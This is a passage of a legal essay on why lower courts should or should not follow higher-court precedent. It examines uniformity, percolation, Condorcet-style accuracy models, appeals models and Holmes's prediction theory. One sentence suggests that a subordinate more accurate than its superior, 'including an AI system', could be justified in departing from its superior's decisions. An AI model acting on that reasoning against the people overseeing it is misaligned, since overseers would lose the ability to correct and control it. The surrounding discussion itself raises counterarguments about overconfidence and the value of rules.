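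The company relied on the narrow reading and learns of the change only after it is sued. It can then run two policies or apply the stricter one everywhere. If it applies the stricter one everywhere, the Ninth Circuit has in effect made the rule for the Texas depot. A driver who works in both states has a reason to sue in California, if the rules on where to file allow it.

Now suppose that the Fifth Circuit also disobeys the Supreme Court and abandons the precedent. Its disobedience makes the law uniform again, so both drivers win, the company faces one rule, and nobody gains by suing in California.

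### Why any common answer would do

The example shows an advantage and a weakness of the uniformity argument. The advantage is that the argument does not depend on whether the precedent is right. A judge who is sure that the Supreme Court misread Title VII can still see the point of applying the same reading as everyone else.

The weakness of the uniformity argument is that any common answer would make the law uniform, whichever court gave it. If every federal court had to follow whichever court of appeals ruled first, federal law would be about as uniform as it is under a duty to follow the Supreme Court. Congress used another method for patents in 1982, when it created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Almost every patent appeal goes to that court, so patent law can be nearly uniform without Supreme Court rulings.

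Lower courts have practical reasons to coordinate on the Supreme Court. Two circuits might rule on the same question in the same week, and judges could then argue about which case came first or whether the earlier one decided the point. There is only one Supreme Court, and when it changes its mind, every other court can change with it. These reasons favor having a single court that everyone follows, but they would apply just as well to a specialized court in the middle of the hierarchy. To show that the answer should come from the highest court, a defender needs a further claim, such as that higher courts are more often right.

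### Frost's case against uniformity

Frost argues that judges and scholars have assumed the value of uniformity without examining it. She objects to pursuing uniformity for its own sake, and especially to the Supreme Court's habit of taking minor cases because lower courts disagree. For example, she asks whether the country needed the Court to decide if a signature on a notice of appeal could be typed. She does not say that uniformity is worthless, and she limits her argument to statutes and regulations.

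Frost's main premise is that an ambiguous statute has several reasonable readings and no single right one. In *Howard Delivery Service v. Zurich American Insurance* (2006), a bankrupt company owed premiums for workers' compensation insurance. The insurer would be paid ahead of other creditors if this insurance counted as "an employee benefit plan". The circuits had split three to two, and the Supreme Court ruled against the insurer six to three but admitted that the question was close. Frost thinks that either reading was legitimate and that the split would at most have made the insurance slightly more expensive in some places.

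On equal treatment, Frost notes that Americans already live under different laws in different states. Texas can execute people for crimes that carry no death penalty in Massachusetts. An obvious objection is that voters in the two states chose those laws, whereas nobody in California voted for the Ninth Circuit's reading of Title VII. Frost answers that Congress implicitly leaves ambiguities to judges, and that judges tend to share the outlook of their region, so regional readings may please more people than a national one. Her answer seems weak for a civil rights statute, because Congress often passes such laws to override regional preferences, and workers in hostile regions are the ones who need the national rule.

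Frost's argument is stronger on costs to business. An empirical study by the law professor Arthur Hellman found that most unresolved circuit splits made no difference to organizations operating across circuits, since many concerned issues like the elements of crimes or the rights of defendants. Where a split does matter, a company can usually follow the stricter rule everywhere. Frost concedes that the strictest circuit then controls conduct in the rest of the country, but says that if its rule is bad, the fault lies in the rule itself, and the problem would be worse if every circuit adopted it. She also sees little harm in forum shopping, because Congress chose to give litigants a choice of courts and could narrow it.

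Frost found no evidence for the empirical claim that splits damage public confidence. She cites opinion polls in which the public trusted federal judges more than the other branches, though the books she relies on date from 1989 and 1999. Few people probably follow disagreements about issues such as bankruptcy priorities closely enough to lose confidence in the courts because of them.

Part of Frost's case is now weaker. She cited *Chevron* (1984), in which the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as proof that the law tolerates more than one legitimate reading. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, as Bradley and Grove recount, and wrote that a statute has a single best meaning even when it is hard to find. A judge who accepts that cannot regard both sides of a split between courts as right. Even under *Chevron*, as Frost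 acknowledged, an agency could adopt only one reading at a time for the whole country.

Frost would leave most of the work of unifying the law to Congress, which wrote the ambiguous statutes and can hold hearings. But a study she cites found that Congress tried to resolve at least 19 circuit splits between 1990 and 1998, or about two a year. She expects Congress to do more if the courts do less, and there is some evidence that it is more likely to act when the Supreme Court does not seem ready to. Congress would still have to resolve about twenty times as many splits to match the Court.

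Several courts of appeals say that they will not create a circuit split without a "compelling" reason. Sandler (2024) replies in *Uncompelling Uniformity* that they should decide cases without regard to uniformity and leave it to the Supreme Court and Congress. Bennett (2023), by contrast, rejects separate circuit law as impossible and undesirable, on the ground that different law implies a different legal system.

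Frost is discussing questions that the Supreme Court has not answered, and she wants it to leave more of them alone, so her argument is not directly about disobeying the Court. It still weakens the uniformity case for the vertical duty, because if two reasonable readings of Title VII do little harm before the Court rules, it is not obvious why they do great harm afterward. One difference is that people rely on a Supreme Court ruling. Frost ranks stable and predictable rules above uniform ones, and the trucking company's complaint is mainly that the law changed without warning. On her premises, helping people plan is probably a better reason for obedience than treating them equally.

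### What a higher court can learn from disagreement

Disagreement among lower courts may also be useful. Lawyers call it percolation when several courts consider a question before the Supreme Court settles it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 1995 that percolation may help the Court reach a better-informed and more lasting answer.

Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts* (2013), turned this idea into a formal model. In the basic version, all judges have similar preferences, but nobody is sure which of two legal rules is better. Lower courts decide one after another, each using its own judgment. After each decision, the Supreme Court either takes the case and chooses a rule for the whole country, or waits for another court to decide. Waiting gives the Court more information, but once the lower courts conflict, it also prolongs the conflict, so the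 Court has to find the best moment to stop waiting.

Suppose A and B start out equally likely to be the better rule, and each lower court has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If *a* courts have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the odds that A is better are 1.5 to the power (*a* − *b*).

If the first court chooses A and the second chooses B, the Supreme Court has a 50% chance of choosing correctly now and a 60% chance after one more ruling, so it may be worth waiting. If five courts choose A before a sixth chooses B, A is about 84% likely to be better. A seventh ruling could not change the Court's choice, and even four more rulings in a row for B would only make the two equally likely to be better. The Court gains little by waiting, while the split continues to do harm. Clark and Kastellec therefore predict that the Court is more likely to step in at once when a split emerges late, and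 they found evidence that it does.

These numbers depend on the lower courts judging independently. Five independent rulings for A make it about 88% likely to be better, but if four of the courts copied the first, the likelihood stays at 60%. Real courts fall in between. Taboni's data do not fit a model in which circuits learn nothing from one another, and a ruling's influence seems to depend on the leaning of the court that made it. Ideologically more distant courts were more likely to disagree with a ruling that matched the issuing court's leaning and less likely to disagree with one that went against it. This makes sense, because a decision to exclude evidence from a police search is a stronger sign that the search was intrusive if conservative judges made it.

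A higher court may also learn from arguments, which are not captured by counting rulings. In a 2016 model by the political scientist Deborah Beim, which *The Judicial Hierarchy* describes, two lower courts rule, and the Supreme Court can review at most one of the cases before choosing a liberal, moderate or conservative doctrine. The Court cannot see the litigants' arguments directly, so it infers them from the decisions. The most informative case usually comes from the side the Court ends up rejecting, which would help explain why the Court reverses more often than it affirms.

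Some evidence suggests that the justices learn in this way. Lindquist and Klein studied the splits that the Court resolved from 1985 to 1995 and found that it tended to side with the majority of circuits. But the same pattern would appear if the justices ignored the lower courts and found the same arguments convincing.

Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, doubt that the benefits of letting a question percolate through the lower courts usually outweigh the drawbacks, which include delay, repeated litigation and years of uncertainty. They think that once the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case, briefs from the parties and outside groups and commentary from scholars would supply many of the ideas and facts that percolation would. They suggest that the Court could instead take a case early and ask lower courts for their opinions on the question while the case is pending.

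Coenen and Davis's objection to percolation is stronger for arguments than for experience. A good brief can contain every argument a court of appeals would have thought of, although its author is paid to favor one side, but it cannot show what happens when employers operate under the broad reading of Title VII for five years. Coenen and Davis accept that percolation sometimes produces information the Court could not easily get elsewhere, but they think whether it does so depends too much on the issue to justify a general presumption in its favor.

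Percolation normally ends when the Supreme Court rules, because the vertical duty then requires lower courts to follow its decision. Bradley and Grove suggest that the Court might still benefit from lower-court experiments when it is considering departing from one of its precedents. This is a reason to tolerate some departures, but a limited one, because a judge can explain why a precedent is wrong and still follow it, as Florida requires of its intermediate courts. The justices then get her argument without a split and lose only the chance to see the alternative in operation. They also learn less from a judge who departs because she has predicted their votes, since she is telling them what she thinks they already believe.

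### When departures do the most harm

The damage to uniformity depends on how many courts depart from a precedent and whether they adopt the same alternative. Suppose there are twelve regional circuits of equal size, which make 66 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs in which two people with identical claims, one in each circuit, would face different law.

| What the circuits do | Pairs with different law |
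|---|---|
| All follow the precedent | 0 |
| One departs | 11 |
| Six depart in the same way | 36 |
| Four follow it, and two groups of four adopt different alternatives | 48 |
| Each adopts its own reading | 66 |
| All depart in the same way | 0 |

If *k* of the twelve circuits depart from a Supreme Court precedent in the same way, *k*(12 − *k*) pairs of circuits conflict. This number rises until six have departed, then falls. A court that cared only about uniformity should therefore follow a precedent while most other courts do, and drop it once most have dropped it. If eleven circuits have departed, all the remaining conflict comes from the one that still follows the Supreme Court.

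Uniformity thus gives judges a strong reason not to depart from a precedent merely because they think it is wrong, since they are likely to disagree about which precedents are wrong. The new district judge imagined on The Volokh Conspiracy faces questions that divided the justices 5–4. If lower-court judges divide in the same proportion and each follows her own view, two chosen at random will disagree on any such question about 49% of the time.

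Lower courts are more likely to depart from precedent in the same way when they rely on something every judge can see, such as the justices' published votes. Even then, judges may interpret the evidence differently, as the courts of appeals did when they counted votes against the *Lemon* test and disagreed about how much of it was left.

Uniformity gives a judge almost no reason to wait for the Supreme Court to overrule a precedent if every court would depart from it in the same way. That would happen when the Court has plainly rejected the precedent without formally overruling it and only one alternative is left. The remaining drawbacks are the conflict between courts until all of them adopt the new rule, and the losses to people who planned around the old one.

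## Error costs: models of who is more likely to be right

Lower courts could make federal law uniform by following almost any court. One reason to follow the highest is that it gets the law wrong less often. *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below* (Re, 2016) lists this among the models scholars use to explain lower courts' duty to follow higher ones, and describes it as viewing higher-court rulings as "comparatively proficient". If the claim is true, a judge who thinks a precedent is wrong should bear in mind that she is probably mistaken.

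The claim assumes that legal questions have right answers. Philosophers of law dispute this for hard cases, but as Vermeule (2007) points out in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, even the doubters rarely deny that some cases have right answers. Some legal questions are partly factual, and others are about which rule would best serve an agreed goal.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe how often a court is right. When the Supreme Court reverses a court of appeals, we know that they disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. Defenders of the claim therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly about the conditions in which judges work.

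### Working conditions

The Supreme Court has far more time for each case than the courts below it. *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (Bruhl 2014) counts more than 35,000 cases that the federal courts of appeals decided on the merits in 2013, when the Supreme Court was deciding about 80 a year. The gap in time per case is smaller than it looks, because the justices and their clerks also have to choose those 80 from thousands of petitions.

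The justices also get better help than lower court judges. They have large and able staffs, and specialist advocates increasingly argue the cases. Almost every case attracts amicus briefs, in which outsiders offer the court arguments and information. The federal government alone was filing them in about 75% of the nonconstitutional civil cases in which it was not already a party. Lower courts receive fewer such briefs, and the lawyers' work there is weaker and more uneven.

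These resources matter most when a question requires research. Williams (2022) lists limited time and resources among the obstacles that lower courts face if they try to decide cases by the Constitution's original meaning. The Alabama judge who upheld a school prayer law based on his own historical study did that research with a trial judge's resources.

Bruhl thinks that any difference in ability between the justices and lower-court judges matters much less than the difference in their working conditions. The justices come from a national pool and have elite credentials, which probably makes them better at constitutional theory and worse at understanding ordinary people's lives. If he is right, the Court's advantage should shrink when its working conditions get worse, as when it rules on an emergency request with little time to think.

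The Supreme Court also benefits from coming last. After an issue has percolated through the lower courts, the justices can check several opinions and perhaps see how each rule has worked. But once the Court rules, lower courts have the advantage of coming later. Following Blaise Pascal and Jeremy Bentham, Vermeule argues that earlier generations were not older and wiser than the present one, since they had less experience. A judge applying a 1953 arbitration precedent in 1989 could look back on 36 years of arbitration that the 1953 justices had not seen.

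Lower-court judges also know some subjects better than Supreme Court justices do. Bankruptcy judges see more bankruptcies, and trial judges see how rules of evidence work in a courtroom. When Bruhl wrote, only one of the nine justices had ever been a trial judge. He cites Caminker's example that district judges may be better placed to judge whether excluding illegally obtained evidence deters police misconduct, because they regularly hear police officers testify. He also cites a study by Eric Hansford, who found tentative evidence that the Supreme Court affirms a circuit more often in subjects where that circuit has more experience.

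Bruhl concludes that the Supreme Court is usually more capable than any one lower court, and this seems right as a generalization. The case for courts of appeals being more capable than district courts is weaker. Appeals judges have the advantage of sitting in panels of three, but their dockets are crowded too, and they share few of the Supreme Court's special advantages.

### What more judges add

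In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If each member of a group is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority will be right more often than a single member of average ability, and the chance that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If each of three judges is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. A majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for courts of one, three and nine judges.

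| Each judge is right | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78% | 90% |

If every judge is right 60% of the time, a district judge is 5 percentage points more likely to be right when deferring to a three-judge panel and 13 points more likely when deferring to the Supreme Court. If judges are wrong more often than right on a certain kind of question, as in the top row, adding judges makes the court more likely to be wrong.

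These percentages apply before anyone knows how the judges voted. Once the vote is known, the probability that the decision is right depends on the margin. At 60% accuracy, a unanimous decision by nine justices is about 97% likely to be right. In a 5–4 decision, four votes on each side cancel out, so the decision is only 60% likely to be right, the same as one judge's opinion. If a district judge of equal ability disagrees with it, the count is five to five. If all three judges of an appeals panel disagree with it, their side leads seven to five, and the precedent is only about 31% likely to be right.

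The actual duty does not depend on the margin, since a 5–4 precedent binds lower courts as firmly as a unanimous one. Counting judges can also weaken the case for the duty, because far more judges sit below the Supreme Court than on it. Bruhl uses the theorem to ask whether the Supreme Court should defer to lower courts. If 10 of 15 lower-court judges agree on an answer, and each is right 60% of the time, that answer is almost 90% likely to be right. A unanimous Supreme Court would outweigh those 15 judges even if each justice were also right only 60% of the time. But to prefer the answer of a Court divided 5–4 or 6–3, one has to believe that each justice is right more often than a lower-court judge, which again depends on the working conditions.

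### Where courts break the theorem's assumptions

The theorem requires independent votes. Vermeule explains that judges may discuss a case and persuade one another and still vote independently, as long as no judge votes a certain way because another did. If four of the nine justices always voted with a fifth, those five would decide every case, and the Court would be right as often as the fifth justice alone, or 60% of the time. No court's votes are that dependent, but Bruhl notes that judges on appeals panels may go along with a colleague because they dislike dissenting, so a unanimous panel may represent fewer than three independent opinions.

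Courts also copy earlier decisions, so a run of matching decisions is less informative than it looks. Economists call this an informational cascade when judges copy because they reasonably trust the earlier courts' combined judgment over their own. Vermeule argues that this weakens the defense of precedent as accumulated wisdom, because the more judges have followed precedent for this reason, the less wisdom has accumulated.

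A remark from a higher court can have a similar effect. In the early years of the federal law against age discrimination in employment, lower courts overwhelmingly held that workers could challenge policies that hit older people harder, even without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court remarked that intentional discrimination was the essence of what Congress had prohibited, but left open whether the law covered anything more. Most circuits that then considered the question for the first time rejected claims without proof of intent, and some circuits that had accepted such claims changed sides. The number of circuits on each side therefore partly reflected how much weight judges had given the remark. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed these claims and dismissed its earlier remark as beside the point.

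The theorem also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. In *Harris v. United States* (2002), the Supreme Court let judges, rather than juries, find facts that raise a defendant's minimum sentence. Lower courts rejected many challenges to the practice because *Harris* ruled them out. The Court overruled *Harris* in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) and reversed a court of appeals that, as Bruhl puts it, had decided "correctly". The court of appeals had to decide whether *Harris* applied, while the Supreme Court asked whether *Harris* was right, so the fact that lower courts have followed a precedent for years is not evidence that it is correct.

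Vermeule mainly objects that the argument makes the wrong comparison. In a constitutional case, a judge who sets precedent aside might defer to the legislature that passed the law rather than rely on her own reasoning alone, and a legislature has many more members than the Supreme Court. Legislators may vote with their party or never consider whether a law is constitutional, so their votes are hardly independent answers to the judge's question. Still, comparing nine justices with one district judge favors the justices too much if the district judge is siding with Congress.

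### Judges as a team

Some scholars model the courts as a team in which every judge wants the fewest wrong decisions overall but has limited time and information. In principal-agent models, by contrast, lower-court judges may want different results from the judges above them. Team models are useful for testing the vertical duty because scholars can use them to examine whether judges would have a reason to obey even if they all shared the same goals.

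Lewis Kornhauser's 1995 team model, which *The Judicial Hierarchy* summarizes, assumes that judges make better decisions when they put in more effort. A system with limited resources should therefore concentrate effort on the decisions that will settle many cases. Suppose the same legal question comes up in 1,000 cases. A district judge needs 20 hours to work it out and is right 70% of the time. The Supreme Court spends 2,000 hours on it, including the clerks' time, and is right 80% of the time. Reading and applying the Court's answer takes a district judge one hour.

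In a hypothetical example, district judges who each work out the answer for themselves spend 20,000 hours in total and decide about 300 cases wrongly. If they all follow the Supreme Court, the judiciary spends 3,000 hours and decides an average of 200 cases wrongly. Following the Court would save 17,000 hours even if it were no more accurate than a district judge, and judges could spend that time on the facts of each case. The saving is large whenever the same question comes up often.

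In Kornhauser's model, trial judges should follow the courts above them but not each other. A trial judge who has put little effort into a question is not worth copying, and appellate judges learn more if trial judges decide independently. Appellate judges should usually follow their own court's precedents, because they can better spend their time on unanswered questions.

Badawi and Baker (2014), in *Appellate Lawmaking in a Judicial Hierarchy*, model the saving in more detail. They place accident cases on a line from 0, where the defendant took every precaution, to 1, where the defendant took none. Under existing precedents, a defendant is not liable at 0.1 and is liable at 0.95. A trial judge reasons from the nearest precedent, and the analogy takes more effort the further away that precedent is. A case at 0.5 is slightly closer to 0.1, so the defendant wins. If the appellate court then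 holds a defendant liable at 0.7, the nearest precedent is only half as far away, and the plaintiff wins. The new precedent makes the case easier to decide and changes the result to the one the appellate court prefers. But Badawi and Baker do not assume that the appellate court's preference is correct, so their model explains how precedent saves effort without showing that it prevents mistakes.

### What models of appeals explain

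Other team models are about appeals. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that litigants often know when a court has made a mistake, and that an appeals process uses that knowledge. Suppose a trial court gets 30 of 100 cases wrong, and the losers appeal in 25 of those 30 but in only 5 of the 70 correct ones. An appeals court that is right 80% of the time corrects 20 mistakes and introduces one, which leaves 11. Reviewing all 100 cases would leave 20, so the court does better by hearing only the 30 that the losers chose to appeal.

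Cameron and Kornhauser (2006) conclude in *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies* that the best hierarchy for correcting errors has exactly three tiers if litigants select perfectly which cases to appeal. In their model, both sides know after the trial who should have won, but the judges may not. A loser who should have won will appeal, so an appeals court that cannot tell who is right infers from the appeal that the trial court made a mistake. This gives a loser who deserved to lose a reason to bluff by appealing too. A third tier removes that reason, because the other side would take a reversal to the supreme court and win.

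The supreme court must be accurate enough to deter litigants from trying the same bluff there. Let *d* be the damages at stake, *c* the cost of an appeal, and *π* the probability that the supreme court discovers the truth. A bluff succeeds only if the court fails to discover the truth, so the expected gain is (1 − *π*)*d*. Litigants will not bluff if this is less than *c*, so *π* must be greater than 1 − *c*/*d*. If $100,000 is at stake and an appeal costs $10,000, the supreme court must discover the truth more than 90% of the time. When this condition holds, every case ends correctly without the supreme court having to hear it.

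No real system works this well, but the model is useful because it shows that a lower judge may have to rule against her own best guess about a case so that the system as a whole makes fewer mistakes. This is even clearer when *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Cameron and Kornhauser 2005) assumes that the defendant always knows whether he is liable but the plaintiff may not. A trial judge who has learned nothing decisive should then rule against the defendant, even if she thinks he is probably not liable, because he will appeal if he is not liable and give up if he is.

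That is similar to what the vertical duty requires of a judge, but these models do not establish the duty. Cameron and Kornhauser say they are modeling how courts correct errors, not how courts make law. If appeals corrected every mistake, lower courts would hardly need precedent. The models support tiers of courts and a right of appeal because they show that a higher court can correct mistakes with few resources when litigants bring it the right cases. That does not mean its past opinions are right about the next case.

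Scholars also disagree about how appeals affect trial judges. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal leads trial judges to make better decisions in the first place. In Hubert's formal model, even an unbiased judge may start to favor the litigant with more resources if she dislikes reversal enough, and appeals allow unbiased judges to put less effort into getting cases right. A hierarchy therefore does not necessarily minimize mistakes, even when all its judges are unbiased.

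### When a lower court disagrees

A judge tempted to depart from a precedent needs to know how often the higher court is right when they disagree. That depends on her own accuracy as well as the higher court's. Suppose the two courts judge yes-or-no questions independently, and the higher court is right 80% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 such questions if the lower court is right 70% or 90% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either court's accuracy.

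| Result in 100 questions | Lower court right 70% of the time | Lower court right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both courts right | 56 | 72 |
| Only the higher court right | 24 | 8 |
| Only the lower court right | 14 | 18 |
| Both courts wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Higher court right when they disagree | 24 of 38 (63%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. The higher court's odds of being right are 4 to 1. Dividing them by the lower court's odds gives the odds that the higher court is right when the two disagree. If the lower court is right 70% of the time, its odds are 7 to 3, so the higher court's odds in a disagreement are about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. If the lower court is right 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1, so the higher court's odds are 4 to 9, or 31%.

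If only the number of wrong decisions matters, a lower court should depart from the higher court's rulings on the kinds of question where the lower court is more accurate. On this argument, a district judge's twenty years of experience in patent law could justify a departure, though it would not under the hierarchy theory. The same would be true of any subordinate more accurate than its superior, including an AI system.

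A lower-court judge deciding whether to follow a precedent should consider how often she is right when she feels as sure as she does now. She might be right 70% of the time overall but 95% of the time when she is certain. In that case, if she is certain that the precedent is wrong, the higher court is only about 17% likely to be right, and she should depart from the precedent.

Judges may, however, feel certain too easily. If a judge is right only 75% of the time when she feels certain, the higher court is still more likely to be right when the two disagree, at 57%. She may have no good way of finding out whether she is overconfident, because a reversal shows only that the higher court disagrees with her. Overconfident judges can still be useful to later courts. Vermeule mentions research suggesting that overconfident people help to break cascades, because they report what they think when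 others would follow the crowd. But the parties before an overconfident judge face a greater risk of a wrong decision.

### Costs that the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that the two courts make their mistakes independently. In practice, their judges read the same statutes, hear similar arguments and went to similar law schools, so the courts will often be wrong together. Suppose both courts are wrong on 15 of the 100 questions instead of 6, while the higher court is still right 80% of the time and the lower court 70%. They now disagree on only 20 questions, and the higher court is right on 15 of them, or 75%. Shared mistakes make disagreement rarer, but when the courts do disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. If that is the lower court, shared mistakes strengthen the case for letting it depart from the higher court's decisions.

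Obedience can also make all the lower courts wrong together. If 1,000 judges decide a question separately and each has a 70% chance of being right, about 300 will get it wrong. If they all follow a higher court that has an 80% chance of being right, the expected number of wrong decisions falls to 200, but there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. A mistake that every court repeats may be harder to notice, because no court applies a different rule to compare it with.

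Even when a judge who departs from precedent is right, the loser will probably appeal, and the winner will have to defend the ruling. If judges may depart whenever they think a precedent is wrong, lawyers will also have a reason to attack precedents in many more cases. A judge who spends five hours on such an argument before rejecting it has lost much of the time that precedent was supposed to save. Over 1,000 such cases, judges would spend 5,000 hours, even if none of them ever departed from precedent.

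These costs raise the accuracy a lower-court judge needs to justify departing from a higher court. Suppose the higher court is right 80% of the time. If a departure costs a fifth as much as a wrong decision, whether or not the judge is right, she would have to be right about 86% of the time. If it costs half as much, she would have to be right about 92% of the time, and if it costs just as much, she should never depart. These thresholds assume that her ruling stands. If a higher court soon restores the old rule, her departure has put the parties through an appeal without preventing a mistake.

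A departure can also cause mistakes elsewhere, because other people rely on the precedent. A police department trains its officers on the Supreme Court's rule about searches. If one judge announces a better rule, the officers no longer know which rule the next judge will apply, and some of them will probably guess wrong. Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron, in *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries*, find a similar effect in a model of judges who have no authority over one another but want to apply the law consistently. These judges give extra weight to opinions that all of them can see, such as those of prominent judges, because a visible opinion helps them coordinate. As a result, they sometimes agree on a worse interpretation. A Supreme Court precedent is about as visible as a legal opinion can be, so it can help judges coordinate even when it is wrong.

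### Rules against case-by-case judgment

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a rule can produce fewer mistakes than case-by-case judgment even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer, because people who are free to set it aside when it seems wrong will also set it aside when it is right. This general argument gives a judge a reason not to depart from a higher court's ruling whenever she estimates that she is more likely to be right, even though the calculation seems to support doing so.

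Vermeule gives an example from outside the law. Someone who has to solve a series of math problems might do best by always adopting the answer of a colleague in the mathematics department, even when strongly convinced that the colleague is wrong. (He is explaining the logic of such a policy, and he doubts that constitutional precedents deserve this much trust.)

Suppose that 80 of 100 precedents are right. A judge who always follows precedent makes 20 mistakes. A second judge follows a precedent unless she thinks it is wrong. She correctly rejects 12 of the 20 bad precedents, but she also rejects 16 of the 80 good ones. She makes 24 mistakes, because she follows 8 bad precedents and rejects 16 good ones. She is right about most of the good precedents and most of the bad ones, but she still does worse than the first judge because there are four times as many good precedents to reject by mistake.

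This does not prove the rule should have no exceptions. A judge who departed from precedent only when a mistake was glaring might catch 4 of the bad precedents and wrongly reject 1 of the good ones. That would leave 17 mistakes, fewer than under strict obedience. Vermeule quotes the law professor David Strauss, who describes respect for past practice as a benefit of the doubt that a person may withdraw when "quite confident" that the practice is wrong. On the evidence about accuracy alone, a strong presumption of this kind seems easier to defend than an absolute duty.

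It is harder to say whether the exception would stay narrow. Each judge would use it when she felt certain, and the judges with the worst judgment might use it most. A defender of the absolute rule can reasonably argue that a system with hundreds of judges should not rely on each of them to know when she is exceptional. But this argument depends on how judges would behave if they were allowed to depart from precedent. It is also weaker if someone other than the judge can check her record, or if the exception covers only mistakes that most judges would recognize.

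Re offers judges a more modest option, "narrowing from below", in which a lower court reads a precedent more narrowly than the best reading would suggest, but still reasonably. In a post on SCOTUSblog, he observes that lower courts can sometimes see that the Supreme Court has written too broadly to allow for legal nuances or changing facts. Narrowing limits the harm from such a mistake and leaves the precedent in force for the cases it clearly covers. If the lower court is wrong, its mistake also affects fewer cases than open departure would. Narrowing still has some of the drawbacks of open departure, since courts may narrow the same precedent in different ways.

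## Prediction and proxy: the arguments for and against

A judge who narrows a precedent still treats it as the law for the cases it clearly covers. Under the prediction theory, a judge would instead treat the precedent as evidence of how the higher court would decide her case now. If other evidence outweighs it, she should rule against the precedent, even though the higher court has not overruled it.

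### Law as prophecy

The theory borrows from Oliver Wendell Holmes's account of law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, argued that people hire lawyers because courts can use the power of the state to take their money or lock them up, and they want to know when they are in danger of that. He concluded that the object of legal study is prediction, and that statutes and old cases matter because they help lawyers forecast what judges will do.

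Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would. Such a man does not care about right and wrong, or whether a rule follows from reason. He wants to keep his money and stay out of jail as much as anyone does, so he cares only about what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes largely agreed with this view and defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this account, a duty to keep a contract means only that a person who breaks it will have to pay damages.

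Predicting what judges will do is useful to lawyers, because clients need to know how courts are likely to treat them as well as what the law says. In *SCOTUS Mind-reading Part 2*, the law professor Michael Dorf gives an example from his time as a landlord. He wanted to sell his New York City apartment, but his tenant seemed likely to stay after the lease ended. His lawyer told him that the same law applied across the state but that city judges were friendlier to tenants, so an eviction he was sure to win could take at least six months. Dorf paid the tenant to leave on time.

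The judge in an eviction case cannot use this method, because if the law is a forecast of what the court will do, she has to forecast her own decision before making it. Dorf calls this circular and Holmes's definition a half-truth. He relies on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between external and internal views of law. Someone who takes the external view forecasts what officials will do, while someone who takes the internal view asks what the law requires of her. A lawyer advising a client can take the external view, but a judge has to take the internal one.

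A lower-court judge can partly avoid the circularity of predicting her own decisions, because she can forecast the judges above her. Supreme Court justices have no higher court to forecast, so if law were only prediction, they would have no law to apply. The prediction theory therefore needs another account of law for the highest court, and a reason why lower courts should not use that account too. Holmes, who was explaining how to study law rather than lower courts' duties to higher ones, does not provide such a reason.

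### Learned Hand's dissent

The classic judicial statement of the theory comes from Learned Hand, a judge on the Second Circuit court of appeals, which covers Connecticut. Connecticut taxed companies for the privilege of doing business there. Spector Motor Service, a trucking company that carried goods only across state lines, argued that the Constitution barred states from taxing purely interstate business in this way. Older Supreme Court decisions supported the company, but in 1943 the majority of Hand's court upheld the tax because it concluded that the Supreme Court's newer tax decisions had superseded the older ones.

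Hand dissented. He agreed that a lower court need not wait for a formal retraction when the higher court has plainly foreshadowed a change, but he did not think it had done so here. He warned against taking the "exhilarating opportunity" to anticipate a doctrine that was still far off. He wrote that a lower court's duty is "to divine, as best it can, what would be the event of an ...".

The Supreme Court first sent the parties to the state courts to learn what the tax covered. More than seven years after Hand's prediction, it struck the tax down in *Spector Motor Service v. O'Connor* (1951), as he had expected. In 1977 the Court overruled that decision and accepted roughly the view that Hand's colleagues had taken in 1943. They had correctly anticipated the change in the law, but under Hand's test their ruling was wrong because the change was still 34 years away.

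Hand justified the test by pointing out that the higher court might decline to hear an appeal, or that the parties might not bring one. The lower court's ruling would then be final, and its judges would have imposed a result that they believed the higher court would reject. So for Hand, the duty to predict matters most when no appeal will take place, and its main purpose is not to spare anyone the burden of a reversal.

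### Caminker's proxy model

Evan Caminker's *Precedent and Prediction* (1994) is the fullest theoretical treatment of the idea. It contrasts a proxy model, in which a lower court stands in for the higher one, with a precedent model, in which it applies the higher court's existing decisions as law. Bradley and Grove treat this as basically the same distinction as that between prediction and authority. According to Abramowicz's *Predictive Decisionmaking* (2006), Caminker argued that lower courts should assess what higher courts would probably decide on appeal, rather than judge for themselves what the law should be.

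In most cases, the proxy model requires more obedience than the precedent model. Suppose a statute protects "employees", and no higher court has decided whether the word covers delivery drivers who use their own cars. A district judge thinks it does, but the Supreme Court's opinions on similar statutes suggest that the justices would disagree. She may rule for the drivers under the precedent model, because nothing binds her, but she must rule against them under the proxy model. A proxy judge may be free of a few old precedents that the higher court has turned against, but she gives up her own judgment on every open question where she can predict the higher court's view.

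Federal courts already work this way when they apply state law. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal court hearing an ordinary contract or accident case between citizens of different states must apply state law. If the state's highest court has not settled the point, the federal court generally predicts how that court would rule. The litigants cannot appeal from a federal court to a state one, so, as with Hand's unappealed cases, the prediction may be their only chance of getting the state court's answer.

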